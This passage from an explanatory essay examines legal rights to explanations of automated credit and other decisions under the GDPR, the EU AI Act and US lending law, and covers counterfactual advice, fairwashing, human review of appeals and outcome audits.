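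The GDPR right also applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, though a bank can't avoid it just by having an employee sign off on the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision probably falls outside the rule.

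### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act covers some of these joint decisions. Under *Article 86* (European Commission's consolidated text), a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has significant legal or other effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This is close to process transparency, since a bank would have to explain both how the score arose and how its officer used it.

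The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Software that helps a doctor diagnose cancer normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed there. The biopsy patient would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86 and would have to rely on medical law and her doctor.

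Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. That may be too pessimistic for lending and recruitment, where a person often makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

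Articles 13 and 14 help the person affected only indirectly, because they cover what the user of the system receives and do not entitle a refused applicant to any information. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

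The EU postponed some of these duties in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

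For more than a year, an applicant can formally ask a bank for an explanation even though the bank's supplier doesn't yet have to make the system interpretable.

A loan applicant might not get an explanation, even though Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides a right to one. Under the amended Article 111, in the text on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit model that banks use today, including from Article 86. A bank could therefore argue that the right does not yet cover any credit model, and that an old model stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

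The GDPR is therefore still the main legal basis for explanations in the EU, and it may change too. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission's proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the Omnibus became law.

### Refusal notices in the United States

American law on refused credit is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The same rules apply whether a person, a model or both made the decision, so nobody has to establish how much the loan officer contributed.

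A lender that rejects an applicant has to disclose the principal reasons it actually relied on. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B says the lender must disclose a real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. It also says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

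But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary accepts "length of residence" as a reason, even if the lender doesn't say that it was too short. The applicant with 52 points would learn that her payment record was a problem, but not necessarily that she lost 15 points for it or that she needed 60.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, published guidance in 2022 and 2023 telling lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. An agency can withdraw guidance far more easily than it can change a regulation, but the applicant's right to those reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the guidance wouldn't remove it.

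If the lender used a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may be more useful to her. It requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report. She then has 60 days to ask for a free copy, and she can dispute anything in it that is wrong. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. She could find the stranger's missed payment and have it removed this way without knowing anything about the scoring model, although the reasons in the notice would show her where to look.

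### Advice that doesn't work

Neither American law nor the EU judgment requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant what she could do to get the loan. Lenders can offer that advice anyway, but some applicants have no realistic way to change the result, for instance because their age or events from years ago count against them. In 2019, Berk Ustun and colleagues showed how to check, for linear models, whether any combination of changes an applicant could feasibly make would get her approved. A bank could run this check on everyone it refuses to find out how many have no feasible way to get approved.

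Other advice fails because changing one fact about a person can change others. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made this point in 2020 about the assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. Suppose the software changes only the income in the applicant's file, and the bank tells her that a higher income would help. She finds a better-paid job, which adds 10 points, but she loses the 6 points she had for her years in the old one. Her score is now 56, and the bank refuses her again.

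Advice can also go out of date. If she needs fourteen months to pay off her card, the bank may have retrained its model by then and raised the pass mark to 65. She would then fall 5 points short despite doing exactly what the bank recommended. The advice can help cause the change. If many risky borrowers pay off their cards just to get a loan, a paid-off card becomes a weaker sign of low risk, and the bank has a reason to give it fewer points.

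A bank could recommend changes that would take applicants well above the current pass mark, so that the changes would probably still be enough after an update. Some applicants might then do more than they need to. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as eighteen months, unless the applicant's other circumstances get worse. The bank would then bear the consequences of its own updates, which seems fairer because only the bank can predict and control them.

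### Unfair rules and fair-looking explanations

A true and clear explanation can describe an unacceptable rule, like the imaginary penalty for patients who drive red sports cars. Real cases may be harder to argue. A bank might deduct points for any gap in employment and say so plainly in its letters. Women who stopped work to have children would lose points more often than men. A woman who gets this letter can't point to a wrong fact, because her file is correct. She has to argue that the rule is unfair, but the letter doesn't include the information she needs about how the rule affects other people and whether it predicts repayment.

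With an explanation, the person affected at least knows which rule to challenge. According to the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

An organisation can also choose an explanation that hides the unfairness. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this fairwashing in 2019. They took black-box models that treated groups differently and searched through many short lists of rules that imitated them. Among the lists that closely matched a model's decisions, they found some that looked considerably fairer than the model. A company could publish one of these lists as a summary of how its model works. Slack and colleagues' attack required a specially built model, but fairwashing works even with an unmodified off-the-shelf model.

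An explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The bank finds a simple rule that makes the same decision as the model for 180 of these people. The rule would refuse 10 men whom the model approved and approve 10 women whom the model refused, so it approves 50 men and 50 women. The bank can truthfully say that its explanation matches 90% of the model's decisions, but the mismatches in the other 10% hide the whole gap between men and women.

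The defence against a misleading explanation is to measure fairness on the model's real decisions and never on the explanation. Each refused applicant could also ask whether the published rule matches the model's decision in her case. It does not match for the ten women whom the model refused and the rule would approve.

Designers sometimes hope that explanations will make joint decisions fairer by letting the decision-maker notice when a model is using something it shouldn't. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested this in an experiment published in 2024. Participants read short biographies and decided each person's occupation. They were shown an AI's recommendation, with the words that had influenced it highlighted. Some participants saw highlights on words relevant to the job, while others saw them on words that revealed the person's gender.

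When people saw gendered words highlighted, they considered the AI less fair and overrode it more often, including some recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. When the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, people tended to accept the AI's recommendations, including errors that fitted the stereotypes. The explanations did not help them distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones in either case.

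The explanations' effect on fairness therefore depended on which words they highlighted. This is a problem for lending because a model can discriminate without using any fact that looks suspicious. If it never receives an applicant's sex but penalises gaps in employment, a loan officer will see an ordinary financial reason and have no cause to override it. One experiment on occupations can't show how loan officers would behave, but it fits the earlier evidence that explanations change how much people rely on a machine more than how well they judge its advice.

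### A reviewer who can't change the result

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs another person to hear the challenge. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, but an organisation may do no more than add a reviewer's name to the decision letter.

The person reviewing an appeal may not have time to investigate it. A reviewer who handles forty appeals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about eleven minutes for each, but checking whether a missed payment belongs to the right person might mean writing to another lender and waiting a week. Without that time, the reviewer will look at the same file and score as before and probably reach the same answer. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court found that Uber employees had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud.

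A reviewer may also agree that the rule on employment gaps is unfair to an applicant but lack the authority to lend to anyone with fewer than 60 points. The AI Act deals with this problem better than the GDPR does. From December 2027, organisations that use Annex III systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't limit how many cases one person may handle, so the duty will achieve little unless "support" includes enough time to review them.

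A bank can test whether its appeal process works by secretly adding refusals with known errors to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers uphold most of them, the appeal doesn't work, however clearly the bank explains its decisions. Counting how many refusals reviewers reverse would tell the bank less, because a low number could mean that the original decisions were right.

### Audits find patterns but can't settle a case

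One response to these problems is to check a system's results instead of explaining its decisions. Krishnan proposed this for discrimination, and it has had some success. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores from a Florida county with later arrest records. Among defendants who were not arrested for a new offence within two years, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The journalists found this disparity without knowing the tool's secret weights, and no defendant could have discovered it from an explanation of his own score.

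Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which it considered the proper test of fairness. When groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy both standards. As in the example of the flu patients, comparing results showed a difference but couldn't settle whether it was unfair.

An audit also can't show what happened in one person's case. Suppose a regulator finds that a bank refuses 30% of women but only 24% of men with comparable finances. If 1,000 women applied, the bank refused 300, about 60 more than if it had treated them like the men. A refused woman now knows she has roughly a one in five chance of being among the 60. She can't tell whether she is, and the bank can truthfully say it would have refused most of the 300 anyway.

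An applicant can have a case against a bank even when its mistakes form no pattern. Suppose the bank refused her because it confused her with a stranger who had missed a payment. It may make this mistake once in ten thousand applications and treat every group equally, so it would do very well in an audit. To contest the refusal, she has to know that the bank relied on a missed payment, because otherwise she has no reason to prove that she never missed one. This is the best argument for individual explanations, and it holds even if they don't improve decisions on average, since she is challenging the reasoning in a single case.

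Auditors and applicants can help each other. If dozens of refused women report that their letters mentioned gaps in employment, the regulator knows which rule to test. If the rule turns out to be unfair, the bank has to decide which of the 300 refusals to reopen, which it can do by rescoring the applications without the rule and seeing who reaches 60 points. Each woman who does will then know why the bank refused her, and the bank can offer her the loan.
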